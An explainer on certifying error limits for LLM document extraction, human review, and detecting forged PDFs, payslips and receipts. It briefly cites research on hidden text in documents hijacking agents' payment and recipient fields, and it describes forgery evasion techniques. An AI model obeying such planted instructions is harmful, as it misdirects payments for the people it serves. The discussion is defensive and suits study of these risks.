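where C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* fields out of *a*. The method certifies the threshold if *P* is no more than δ. For 15 errors in 200 fields, *P* is about 0.14. A pipeline with a true error rate of 10% would do this well about one time in seven, so the clinic can't certify the 10% limit with 90% confidence, even though the same counts passed the add-one rule. With 14 errors, *P* would have been about 0.09, which is low enough.

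Testing several thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The clinic could divide δ by the number of thresholds and require *P* to be at most 2.5% for each of the four, but none would pass, since even the strictest has a *P* of about 5%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The clinic starts with the strictest threshold, uses the full 10% for each test and stops at the first failure. The thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass, with a *P* of about 5% and 8%, and 0.80 fails. The clinic therefore accepts 120 of the 400 fields (30% coverage) instead of 200 (50%).

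The order of the thresholds has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results, and the first threshold has to accept enough fields. Nine accepted fields without an error satisfy the add-one rule at 10%, but certifying that rate takes 22. If the first threshold accepts fewer than 22, the sequence stops without certifying anything. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25.

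*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contains an earlier algorithm for producing this kind of certificate. It searches for a threshold and returns a high-probability bound on the error rate of the predictions it accepts. Jin and colleagues used Learn then Test to set the 10% limit in their tests on financial documents.

### Three problems on real receipts

These methods are well established in statistics, but documents break some of their assumptions. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, August 2026) measured the consequences on 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts in the CORD collection. The model saw the recognised text but not the page image, and automatic scoring marked 49.0% of its values correct. Gurram split the receipts at random 40 times, each time using one half to set a threshold for a 10%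 error limit and the other half to measure the error rate.

Errors cluster within documents. If text recognition garbles a receipt, several of its fields will be wrong, so 200 fields from 20 receipts contain less information than 200 fields from 200 receipts. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by a number called the design effect. Gurram estimated it at 1.84 to 2.45. With a design effect of 2, the clinic's 200 accepted fields would count as about 100, and 7 or 8 errors in 100 give a *P* of 0.21 or 0.32 instead of 0.14. On an earlier set of 6,901 fields, the add-one rule produced an average error rate of 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the splits. A version that divided the fields into many small groups reached 12.2% and exceeded the limit in 78%.

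Using the same data twice caused a larger violation. A score performs better on the fields it was trained on than on new ones, so choosing a threshold on those same fields leads to underestimating the error rate on new ones. When Gurram trained a flexible score and set its threshold on the same receipts, the pipeline accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of the accepted values were wrong and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of the splits. When Gurram instead trained the score on half of the calibration receipts and set the threshold on the other half, the pipeline accepted 26.6% of fields with an error rate of 9.2%. Reusing the data made little difference for a simple score with only a few adjustable numbers, so a team could do it for years without harm and run into the problem only when it switches to a better score.

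Gurram found the problem of tied scores by accident. While collecting the data, the software had silently skipped one of the signals that feed the score and recorded it as zero for every field. The calibration data had only 257 distinct scores, compared with 1,702 in the earlier set, and hundreds of fields shared the top values. A threshold has to accept all fields with the same score or none of them. The smallest group it could accept had 245 fields, 11.4% of them wrong, so no threshold could pass. Setting the same signal to zero in the intact data cut certified coverage from 3.0% to 0.1%.

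Gurram lists all three as ways the usual rule fails, but their effects differ. Clustering and reused data let too many errors through, while tied scores make the pipeline send nearly everything to reviewers. Sending so much to review is expensive, but the pipeline still fails closed. The tied scores also led to the discovery of the skipped signal, because certified coverage had fallen when the amount of data doubled.

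### Four levels of guarantee

After repairing the data, Gurram compared four levels of guarantee on all 13,859 fields. All four used a 10% limit, and the certificates also used 90% confidence. The table includes a variant of the field-level certificate that corrects for clustering.

| Guarantee | Coverage (%) | Wrong among accepted (%) | Splits over 10% (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, flexible trained score | 31.8 | 9.6 | 19 |
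| Average, simple score | 21.2 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Certificate that treats fields as independent | 17.1 | 6.8 | 1 |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Certificate that treats documents as independent | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the top row, the error rate averaged 9.6%, but almost half of the splits exceeded the limit. A guarantee that holds only on average allows this. A clinic that used this method once would have had a nearly even chance of missing its target, usually by a modest amount.

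Only the certificate in the bottom row relies on an assumption that fits the data, since receipts are plausibly independent of one another but fields on the same receipt are not. It accepted 6.0% of fields on average and none in 19 of the 40 splits. Its score and threshold still shared data. When Gurram separated the two completely, coverage dropped to 0.6%, mostly because fewer receipts remained for setting the threshold. The stricter guarantee doesn't explain all of the drop from 31.8% to 6.0% either, because all the rows below the first also use the simpler score.

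The document certificate also limits a different quantity, the error rate averaged over documents. Suppose a pipeline accepts 100 values from one long invoice, half of them wrong, and one correct value from each of nine short ones. The average over the ten documents is 5%, but 50 of the 109 accepted values are wrong. A clinic whose invoices vary greatly in length could hold a valid document certificate and still have many wrong values in its database.

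A certificate reduces coverage much less when the error limit is looser. On the earlier, smaller set of fields, it kept 28% of the add-one rule's coverage at a 10% limit and 84% at a 20% limit. At 5% it accepted nothing, because about 200 calibration receipts were too few to certify that limit.

Certificates were less reliable on two other collections. On 175 scanned forms from the FUNSD collection, where 67.6% of values were correct, the field-level certificate accepted 28.0% of fields and exceeded the error limit in 13% of splits, slightly above the permitted 10%. On 42 German forms, it accepted nothing in 33 of the 40 splits, and the error rate was above 10% in 6 of the other 7. A 90% certificate allows for something like this because a split that accepts nothing counts as a success. The exact rates mean little because the splits reuse the same few documents, but a clinic with only 42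 checked documents should not trust a certificate that does accept fields.

### Other models and a human check

Gurram fixed the average-guarantee method in advance and ran it once on values from two other models, setting new thresholds for each. It accepted 16.7% of the values from Claude Haiku 4.5, with an error rate of 9.3%, and 14.9% of the values from the open model Qwen2.5-14B, with an error rate of 9.9%. Both average error rates stayed within the limit, though 38% and 47% of the splits, respectively, exceeded it. The procedure carried over to the new models, but the certificates were no longer useful because at most 0.5% of either model's values could be accepted under them. Both models' stated confidence separated right from wrong values much less well than Sonnet's did.

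Gurram also had three people check 149 fields that the pipeline had accepted under the 10% limit. Working independently and without knowing the automatic verdicts, they found 2 errors (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%). This is the study's most encouraging result because it doesn't depend on the automatic scoring used to set the thresholds.

Gurram attributes the low figure to strict scoring, since 21% of the receipt values that the program marked wrong were right. That explains only part of the difference. By the automatic scores, almost 10% of accepted values were wrong, or about 14 in a sample of 149. Removing 21% of them leaves about 11, but the annotators found 2. Scoring mistakes may be concentrated among the fields with high scores, which could explain the rest. In that case, the thresholds were much stricter than necessary, and reviewers would have received many correct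 values.

Gurram is the study's only author and works for a company, Zasti AI, though the code is public. The receipts and forms come from older public collections, which current models may have seen in training. The clinic therefore can't use the coverage figures to predict results on its own invoices. The three problems are more likely than the figures to carry over, since any invoice has several fields and any team is tempted to reuse its labelled data.

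### When no threshold can meet the limit

Some of the withheld fields are unavoidable, however good the statistics. In June 2026, the independent researcher Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set out how much a pipeline must withhold to reach a given limit. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the limit is α, then

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

At best, a pipeline accepts every correct value and withholds just enough wrong ones to bring the error rate down to the limit. Among Gurram's receipts, 51 of every 100 values were wrong. With a perfect score, a pipeline could accept the 49 correct values and about 5.4 wrong ones before reaching a 10% error rate. It would withhold the other 45.6, which matches the formula. The method of Gurram's that accepted the most values withheld 68.2%. The additional 22.6 points come from the score's imperfect ranking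 and the margin that a limited sample requires.

The clinic can apply this formula before it buys or builds anything. It checks a few hundred fields, estimates the overall error rate and compares that rate with the limit. If the extractor gets 4% of values wrong, a 10% limit requires no withholding, although the clinic still needs to check enough fields to prove that the error rate is below the limit. A 1% limit would require withholding at least 3% of values. If the formula gives 45% and the clinic can't review that many fields, it needs a better extractor or a looser limit, because a better score won't lower that minimum.

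Kotte compared the theory with 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. The six open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, classifying text and extracting JSON records. With limits of up to 20%, three ways of calculating a certificate succeeded for 51, 72 and 80 combinations. In the main run, no certified threshold exceeded its limit on the test data.

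Most of the failures occurred because the models were wrong too often. On one set of questions they got 80% wrong, so a 10% limit would require withholding at least 78% of the answers. On JSON extraction, the average error was only 3.3%, and the certified thresholds withheld nothing. That task is the closest to the clinic's, but it was one dataset out of eight, with 600 examples. The models are also old and mostly small. Newer extractors make fewer errors, so the formula will more often give zero for them, and the size of the calibration set becomes the main constraint.

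In Kotte's tests, combining several scores ranked outputs slightly better on average, but it never produced a certificate where all the individual scores had failed.

### One limit for all fields

An error limit for all fields together can be met even when the most important field exceeds it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents that fill in payment orders and e-mails while an attacker tries to change the contents through hidden text. If one type of field makes up a share *p* of all fields, an overall limit α allows an error rate of up to α/*p* in that type, because all the errors could fall there. If the clinic accepts its five fields equally often, each makes up 20% of the accepted fields, so an overall limit of 2% would allow up to 10% of the accepted invoice totals to be wrong.

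In Rahman and colleagues' experiments on one benchmark, a 10% limit on whole actions kept violations to 2.9% of fields overall but let through every attacked field that specified where a message or payment went. They therefore set a separate threshold and limit for each type of field.

The clinic could do the same for totals and account numbers, provided that it has enough of each. Under the add-one rule, *n* error-free fields can support a limit no lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% limit takes at least 99 account numbers. Certifying that limit with 90% confidence takes 230 account numbers with no errors. The rarest fields in Rahman's experiments were passwords and other credentials, with at most 22 examples per calibration set, so the researchers pooled them with other high-risk fields.

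Separate thresholds can also raise coverage. Gurram divided fields into three groups by how clearly the receipt supported the value, which raised coverage from 13.4% to 21.8% with the simple score. A single threshold has to be strict enough for the worst fields, while separate thresholds can be looser for the well-supported group. But the gain disappeared with the flexible score, which already took the support into account, and a single threshold did better on the FUNSD forms. Each extra group also leaves less data for setting each threshold.

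### What voids a guarantee in use

A guarantee says nothing about documents that differ from the calibration set. Suppose that the clinic's accepted fields have an error rate of 7.5%, and then a new supplier arrives whose invoices contribute 30% of them. If 25% of the new supplier's accepted values are wrong, the overall rate rises to

0.7 × 7.5% + 0.3 × 25% = 12.75%,

although the threshold and the software are the same as before. The VERDICT score failed in this way on unfamiliar shareholder notices.

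Kotte tested a more drastic change by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as from news articles to social-media posts. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases, and in the other two almost everything was withheld. The models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data in all 16 cases, so the limit would have been hard to meet even with thresholds recalibrated on that data.

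Kotte also tried a threshold that adjusts itself after each output, and it exceeded the limit just as often. But as the paper describes the adjustment, the threshold falls after too many errors, which makes the pipeline accept more. If the experiments used the same rule, they don't show whether raising the threshold after too many errors would have worked.

A new version of the extraction model also voids the guarantee, even if it makes fewer errors, because its scores may not mean the same thing. In Gurram's data, Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence scores took only 13 different values, so a threshold tuned to Sonnet's finer scale could fall between two of them. Changing the prompt, the schema or the text-recognition software can have the same effect, and so can skipping a step, like the one whose omission flattened Gurram's scores. The clinic should record which versions it calibrated and, after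 any change, send every field to review until it has a new threshold. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the clinic may notice only a shift in the distribution of scores.

Reviewers see only the fields that the pipeline withheld, so their corrections contain no information about the fields it accepted. This danger is easy to miss because the corrections look like calibration data that takes no extra work to collect. If the model starts to produce made-up due dates with a score of 0.85, they all pass the clinic's 0.80 threshold, and the review queue looks the same as before.

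Adding the corrections to the calibration set can then lower the threshold when it should rise. In the clinic's original sample, 12 of the 60 fields with scores between 0.70 and 0.80 were wrong. Suppose reviewers now find only 3 errors among 60 new fields in that range, and the clinic replaces the old counts with these. The add-one estimate at 0.70 becomes (15 + 3 + 1) / 261, or 7.3%, so the rule lowers the threshold to 0.70. But the 15 errors above 0.80 come from the original sample. If the invented dates have since doubled them to 30 in 200, the true error rate at the new threshold is 33 in 260, or 12.7%. Software that saves only the values a reviewer changed creates the opposite bias. Every saved field below the threshold is then an error, so the threshold can never come down, even if the extractor improves.

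Kotte proves a related result for the reverse case, in which a system is told whether an output was right only if it accepted that output. If the data can change arbitrarily, no such system can guarantee its error rate at every moment unless it accepts nothing. A monitor given the right answer for every output, accepted or not, stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers and accepted 65% to 97% of outputs on data where the limit was achievable. To provide that feedback, the clinic would have to check every invoice by hand.

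Checking a random sample of the accepted fields takes less work. If the clinic checks 22 of a month's accepted fields and finds no errors, or checks 38 and finds one, it can be 90% confident that at most 10% of that month's accepted values were wrong, provided it chose the sample size beforehand. Drawing individual fields at random also avoids the clustering problem, because a small sample from a month's invoices rarely includes two fields from the same invoice.

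Samples this small give many false alarms. A pipeline with a true error rate of 7.5%, comfortably within the limit, would get through 22 fields without an error only 18% of the time. Repeating the test until the pipeline passes would not solve this, because a pipeline with an error rate of exactly 10% has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in twelve monthly tests. A larger sample is a better response to a doubtful result. Until the clinic has one, a pipeline that fails closed sends the fields to reviewers.

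## What should happen when the document itself may be forged?

Most of the safeguards so far compare extracted values with the document, so they can't detect a forgery. Suppose a loan applicant edits a payslip to raise his monthly net pay from €2,150 to €3,150. The pipeline reads €3,150, quotes "Net pay €3,150.00" and finds that text on the page. The print is sharp and the confidence score is 0.99. The extraction is correct, but the lender would be relying on a false income.

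An authenticity flag, which signals that the document may be forged or altered, needs its own place in the record. Mixing it into the confidence score would produce a number that measures neither how accurately the document was read nor whether it is genuine. The flag should pause processing of the document, or the decision that depends on it, without changing the extracted fields. If the pipeline refused to extract anything, as it does for a delivery note in the invoice tray, the reviewer would lose evidence. She needs the €3,150 from the payslip to notice that the applicant's bank statement shows a salary of €2,150.

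The record also has to distinguish "no inconsistency found" from "not checked". If the checking software crashes on a file, a fail-closed pipeline records "not checked" and holds the loan decision. Neither status means the payslip is genuine, which only the employer or its payroll provider can confirm.

### What an edited PDF leaves behind

Many payslips, bank statements and certificates are PDF files, which contain more than the visible page. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (Grobler, Makura and Venter, 2025) describes two ways to save a change to a PDF. The software can rewrite the whole file, or it can add the change to the end of the existing file, which is called an incremental update. After an incremental update, the earlier version may still be in the file. PDFs also carry metadata, such as the name of the program that produced them and their creation and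 modification dates. A bank statement whose metadata names a graphic design tool deserves a closer look.

*Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, September 2026) describes software that combines several such checks for the medical certificates French employees submit for sick leave. The paper cites the national health insurer, which detected and stopped €723 million of fraud in 2025, including €49 million tied to falsified certificates. The software first rejects malformed and malicious files. It then examines the metadata, the file structure, the fonts, the images and anything placed on top of other content. It also runs text recognition on the visible page and compares the result with the text stored in the file.

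On one altered certificate, the stored text named "Dr MILENKOVIC" while the page displayed "Dr POC". A reader who saw only the page had no reason to suspect a change. The software also found content stacked over the whole page and five inconsistencies between dates.

This kind of mismatch affects extraction too. A model that reads the stored text would return Dr Milenkovic, a vision model would return Dr Poc, and each could quote a real passage in support. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery, because the hidden text layer of a scan can contain recognition errors. However, such errors are very unlikely to produce a completely different surname. Documents can also carry text aimed at the model that reads them, so a pipeline should treat everything in a document as data and never as instructions.

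The certificate received a risk score of 54%, which the software labels "High". An unmodified letter scored 33%, or "Moderate", mainly because it lacked XMP, a block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write. These percentages are weighted averages of triggered warnings, so the certificate's score doesn't mean it had a 54% chance of being forged. The published weights cover metadata, structure, overlays, fonts and images, but not the comparison of stored and visible text. That comparison produced the strongest evidence against the certificate, but may have added nothing to its score.

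Millet and colleagues report only three cases, the third of which is a malicious file, and give no error rates. Their study shows that comparing a file's layers can expose an edit, but not how often it does or how many genuine certificates would trigger a warning.

### Comparing a file with others from the same issuer

A feature that is unusual in one organisation's files may be normal in another's. For example, signing software adds a digital signature to a PDF as an incremental update, so a rule that treats every incremental update as suspicious will flag files just for being signed.

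A partly overlapping team tried to solve this problem a month later. In *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) build a profile of each issuer from certificates known to be genuine. The profile records which programs and fonts the issuer uses, how many revisions its files contain and whether they have a QR code. One issuer's files, for example, always listed pypdf as the program, used only Courier and Helvetica, and had no modification date. A forged certificate in that issuer's name listed Canva as the program, used the font DejaVu Sans and had a modification date. The software shows the reviewer each observed value next to the expected one.

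It also scores each group of checks from 0 to 100 by its most serious finding and calculates the overall score as

*S* = max(weighted average of the group scores, 0.9 × highest group score).

Millet and colleagues use a weighted average for most findings, so checks that found nothing can lower the score of a file with a single serious anomaly. The forgery with the Canva metadata scored 85 for metadata and 65 for fonts, but its weighted average was only 37.9 because the other groups found nothing. That average alone would let the forgery through, since the software passes any file that scores 49 or less. The second term, 0.9 times the metadata score, gives 76.5, which the software classes as a falsification.

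El Jakani's team tested the profiles on synthetic certificates from two invented issuers, because real certificates contain health data. The table shows how many files the software flagged.

| Certificates | With issuer profile | With generic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60 genuine | 0 | 60 |
| 300 forged with simpler techniques | 300 | 300 |
| 60 forged to match the issuer's profile | 0 | 60 |

The generic rules gave all 420 files the same score of 49.5, so their flags carried no information. The profiles separated genuine files from the simpler forgeries perfectly, but the 300 forgeries amount to only ten distinct cases, because every file from the same issuer with the same type of edit got the same score. El Jakani and colleagues accept that the test can't estimate error rates in real use.

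In the last row, the researchers changed the date in a font already on the page, restored the original metadata, and got past the profile every time. The software then labels the file "authentic", which the paper defines as consistent with the issuer's earlier files, but few reviewers would read the word that way. A profile also goes out of date when the issuer changes its software, and the issuer's genuine certificates will then trigger warnings until somebody approves a new profile.

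### Scans and photographs

A scan or photograph doesn't preserve the structure of the original PDF, so software has to look for traces of editing in the pixels, such as differences in noise or compression. In *DOCFORGE-BENCH*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on eight collections of altered documents without retraining them. Many detectors ranked altered pixels above genuine ones fairly well, but marked almost none of the altered pixels at the usual threshold of 0.5. Zhao's team attributes this to the small size of the edits, which covered between 0.27% and 4.17% of the page on average, compared with 10% to 30% in the photographs that detectors typically train on.

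Choosing a new threshold with only ten images from the relevant collection closed 39% to 55% of the gap between each detector's usual result and its best possible one. Training on documents was less dependable. One detector trained this way had an F1 of 0.914 for altered pixels on test documents like those it was trained on, but only 0.045 on a set of altered receipts. As with confidence scores, lenders would have to test a detector on the documents they receive.

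The pixel scores in *DOCFORGE-BENCH* leave out genuine pages, so they don't show how often a detector would flag a genuine document. The paper also describes all eight collections as older than generative AI editing, although one of them, a set of identity cards, includes text replaced by AI tools.

*AIForge-Doc* tests AI edits directly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, used two image models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. On one receipt, 27,500.00 became 15,710.64. An edit took less than a second, cost about one cent and typically covered 0.92% of the image. Three detectors then had to separate 812 of the forgeries from their 812 originals:

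| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TruFor, for images in general | 0.751 |
| DocTamper, trained on altered documents | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o, asked whether somebody had altered a number | 0.509 |

TruFor scored well above chance (0.5) at distinguishing the forged values from real ones, despite the abstract's conclusion that detectors can't, but not well enough for a lender to rely on. Newer detectors may do better than TruFor, which dates from 2023, but newer image models may also leave fewer traces than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The program that chose the false totals ignored the items on the receipt, so adding up the items might have exposed some of the forgeries.

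*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group in China, reached a similar conclusion with newer detectors. The group ran 545 photographed documents and 545 ordinary photographs through the same image generators, and set each detector's threshold so that 95% of the real images passed. The best detector caught 72.7% of the generated photographs and 59.4% of the generated documents. Its detection rate for documents ranged from 22.9% to 95.2% depending on the generator and its settings, so the average is a poor guide to how well it would catch forgeries made with another tool. The generators in this test redrew the whole page, whereas someone who forges a payslip may need to change only one number.

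Forged documents are hard to detect partly because many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which may be mostly blank on a form. The traces of forgery are concentrated in certain areas, and Fu and colleagues found them easier to detect where the text was dense. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even the strongest public models were unreliable on their own at recognising unfamiliar synthetic identity cards.

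### What three loan reviewers noticed

Forgers who change an account number or a name on one document have to make the same change everywhere else. In October 2026, Ren, Shen and colleagues tested whether people notice when a forger misses a change (*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, 2026). They started with 47 genuine financial documents belonging to Ren, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents with a PDF editing tool replaced his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, but did not change the amounts, dates or balances. The agents also left mismatches, such as two different account numbers on one statement, and the researchers knowingly kept them.

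Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's package of 42 to 47 files. They knew the work was for research, but not that the files were forged. They returned 132 judgements with written reasons, which Ren compared with the originals. The reviewers called 115 of the forged files clear and 15 suspicious, and asked for more information about 2.

Only 14 judgements (10.6%) gave a reason that Ren could trace to an edit, and all 14 involved identifying numbers. Nine cited account numbers that differed within a file, and three cited taxpayer numbers that differed across forms. The other two cited letters about an account that no longer matched the applicant's brokerage statement.

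| Mismatch in the reviewed file | Judgements | Traceable to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only with other files in the package | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

None of the concerns about appearance identified an actual edit. In seven judgements on savings statements, reviewers wrote that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands and layout. These seven judgements counted among the 14 only because they also mentioned the account numbers. Reviewers suspected three more files because of details that were genuine: a large transfer, an empty account, and tax amounts below one dollar that seemed to lack their first digits.

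Software would do some of this comparison better than people do. A program can compare every account number in 45 files and read parts of a file that reviewers rarely open. Ren's name was still in the bookmarks of some payslips, and no reviewer mentioned it. But honest applicants' files can also contain mismatches, because people have several accounts, change address and receive statements that hide different digits of the same number. The study didn't measure how many false alarms an automatic comparison would produce. A forger who used the same false number throughout would leave no mismatch to find.

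The 10.6% isn't an estimate of how often underwriters detect forgeries. Every file was forged, so the experiment can't show how often the reviewers would suspect genuine ones. Only three reviewers took part, and each saw a different package. They received $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or about one to four minutes per file. Real lenders may also contact the bank or employer before approving a loan. Ren alone decided which concerns matched an edit. The authors work for Scam.ai, which sells detection software, and Ren is also the corresponding author of *AIForge-Doc* and *DOCFORGE-BENCH*. The three studies therefore don't independently support one another, although the results from Fu and colleagues point the same way.

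### Signatures, watermarks and asking the issuer

A careful forger can evade checks that look for traces of forgery. The alternative is to require positive evidence that a document is genuine, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access unless it is permitted. A digital signature provides some of that evidence, because software can use it to check who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

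Most certificates that people exchange have no digital signature, according to El Jakani and colleagues, and scanning a signed PDF removes the signature that software could verify. Researchers have also found ways to change what a signed PDF displays without invalidating its signature. Grobler and colleagues describe an attack in which the forger hides a second version of the content in the file before somebody signs it, then adds a small update afterwards that reveals the hidden version. A pipeline should therefore check which parts of the file the signature covers and whether anyone added to the file after it was signed.

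An issuer can also mark the page itself. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes an invisible watermark that helps software locate later edits. On 100 pages from *AIForge-Doc*, the method located the altered area with a pixel F1 of 0.955, compared with 0.812 for an earlier watermark. These scores are far better than those of detectors that receive an unmarked page, but the researchers watermarked each genuine page before inserting the forged number, and a lender can't add the mark after a payslip arrives. The test also shrank every page to 512 by 512 pixels, too small to read most of the print on a full page, so it provides little evidence about performance on full-size scans.

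Asking the issuer is the most direct check, provided the question goes to the real issuer. Suppose a forger intercepts invoice 2291 and replaces the supplier's bank account number with his own. The new number passes the check-digit test because it belongs to a real account. The dental clinic should call the supplier on the phone number in the clinic's own records, since the forger may also have changed the one on the invoice. Some certificates have a QR code that opens a verification page, but one of the forgeries in the TrustPaper test replaced it with a code that led to another website. The software therefore has to compare the address with one it already knows.

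Confirmation from an issuer proves where a document came from, not that its contents are true. If an employer enters a false salary in its payroll system to help an employee, the payslip is genuine and the payroll provider will confirm it. Only a different source, such as a tax record or the salary payments on the employee's bank statement, can show that the salary is false.

### What a flag means for an honest applicant

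Even a fairly accurate detector is usually wrong when it flags a document, because most documents are genuine. Suppose that a lender receives 10,000 documents and 1% of them are forged. Its detector catches 80% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

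Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right. If the lender rejected every flagged document, it would turn away 495 genuine ones to stop 80 forgeries. In general, if π is the share of forged documents, *s* the share of forgeries that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine documents that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

The result depends heavily on π, which the lender rarely knows. If 10% of the documents were forged, 64% of the flags from the same detector would be right. If 1% were forged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% for half of the flags to be right. The assumed detector is also better than the best one Fu and colleagues tested, which caught 59.4% of the generated documents at the same false-alarm rate.

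Adding more checks can make this worse. If the lender runs six independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and flags any document that fails at least one, it will flag about 26% of genuine documents (1 − 0.95⁶). If it instead runs two independent checks as good as the one in the table and flags only documents that fail both, it will flag 64 forgeries and about 25 genuine documents. That makes 72% of its flags right, but it will miss 36 forgeries instead of 20. Real checks are rarely independent, since a missing metadata block can set off several at once.

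False alarms also add up for the individual. An applicant who submits ten genuine documents to a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 40% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. But the errors are likely to cluster by issuer. If an employer's payroll program never writes XMP metadata, every employee who sends one of its payslips may get the same warning. They can't clear themselves by sending another payslip, because it will lack the metadata too. The lender should count flags by issuer and suspend any rule that keeps flagging documents the issuer confirms are genuine.

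A flag should therefore start an enquiry and never decide an application by itself. The lender can hold the application, ask the employer to confirm the payslip and let the applicant respond. It also needs a deadline, because an unresolved hold has the same effect as a rejection. Once the employer confirms the payslip, the lender should record that, or the old flag may count against the applicant next time.

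There is little published evidence on how well lenders or insurers handle possible forgeries when they use language models. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found none that reported whether the model's scores were calibrated. Gabani also lists appeals and fair procedure among the least developed topics.

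### How to word a flag

With only 14% of flags right, a label such as "forged" or "fraud" would usually be false. It would also give the reviewer a conclusion with nothing to check. A better flag includes the software's finding, the expected result and whether there is a common innocent explanation. The last example below is invented.

| Finding | Claims too much | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Stored and visible text differ | "Forged certificate" | "The stored text names Dr Milenkovic. The page shows Dr Poc." |
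| No XMP metadata | "Moderate risk: 33%" | "The file has no XMP metadata. Many legitimate programs never write it." |
| File matches the issuer's profile | "Authentic" | "Consistent with this issuer's earlier files. Not confirmed by the issuer." |
| Account numbers differ | "Identity fraud suspected" | "Page 1 gives an account ending in 4417. Page 3 gives 9032." |

The third row matters because an unjustified "authentic" may stop a reviewer from looking further. In the lender's example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged documents are forgeries.

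The message to the applicant needs different wording. If the lender told every applicant that the font DejaVu Sans had revealed a forged certificate, the next forger would use Courier, and in the TrustPaper test a forgery with the right fonts and metadata passed every time. To give the applicant enough information to respond, the lender can name the document in question, say that it needs confirmation from the employer, and ask for the original file or permission to contact the payroll provider. If the mismatch involves the applicant's own details, such as two different account numbers, the lender should usually show it to her, because she may have changed banks.

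## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are sent?

Reviewers catch only some of the errors they are sent, and the share depends heavily on what they see on screen. In the experiment closest to the dental clinic's situation, people rejected about 81% of wrong values when shown matching passages from the source, but only about 40% when shown a language model's explanation.

If a pipeline accepts *w* wrong values and sends *r* others to a person who catches a share *h* of them, the number of errors left in the database is

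*w* + (1 − *h*) × *r*.

The pipeline that accepted 70 of 100 fields, 7 of them wrong, sent the other 30 for review. If 10 of those 30 were also wrong, a reviewer who caught 80% of them would leave 9 errors in total, and one who caught 40% would leave 13, compared with 17 without review.

Filling a blank is also a different task from confirming a suggestion, and most of the research concerns confirmation. A clinic employee who receives invoice 2291 with the due date field blank has to look for the date. If the screen shows her a total of €1,340.00 and a "confirm" button, she can finish without opening the invoice.

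### A model and a research assistant on the same reports

In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with a research assistant on 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. The reports concerned endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. The task was to fill in 185 fields for each report, and the team scored the results against labels that an expert had made and double-checked. The models were small enough to run on the team's own computer, which kept the patients' data private.

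The assistant got 98.4% of the fields right. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0%, and the other two got 80.5% and 78.9%. That is an average of about 3 wrong fields per report for the assistant and 26 for the best model, whose accuracy varied by type of field:

| Type of field | Number of fields | Accuracy of gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3 |
| Number | 6 | 92.7 |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0 |
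| Category | 157 | 77.3 |

If every field counts equally, as the paper describes, these figures don't fit the overall accuracy. A score of 77.3% on the categories would limit the total to about 81%, even with perfect scores on all the other fields. The breakdown may use a different counting method, so its ranking is more useful than its exact values.

The ranking makes sense. A date is easy to recognise and has one correct format, and most of the model's errors on dates and numbers were omissions or measurements it had not split up properly. To fill in a category, the model has to work out what a sentence means. A sentence that rules out a nodule still contains the word "nodule", and different doctors use different names for the same finding. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine but sometimes broke the rules for data entry. One common error was reading a nodule's three dimensions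 correctly but not entering them in three separate fields. Medical knowledge doesn't help with a rule like that, which is easy to forget after hours of copying.

Li and colleagues call these error patterns complementary and propose that software check the formats while people review the fields that need interpretation. The division is sensible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. With only 3 errors per report, the assistant must have been right on at least 98% of the categories, but the paper doesn't give human accuracy by type of field, so readers can't tell whether the model was better on dates and numbers. The assistant also worked from the reports without seeing the model's output, so the study can't show how many of the model's 26 errors a reviewer would have noticed.

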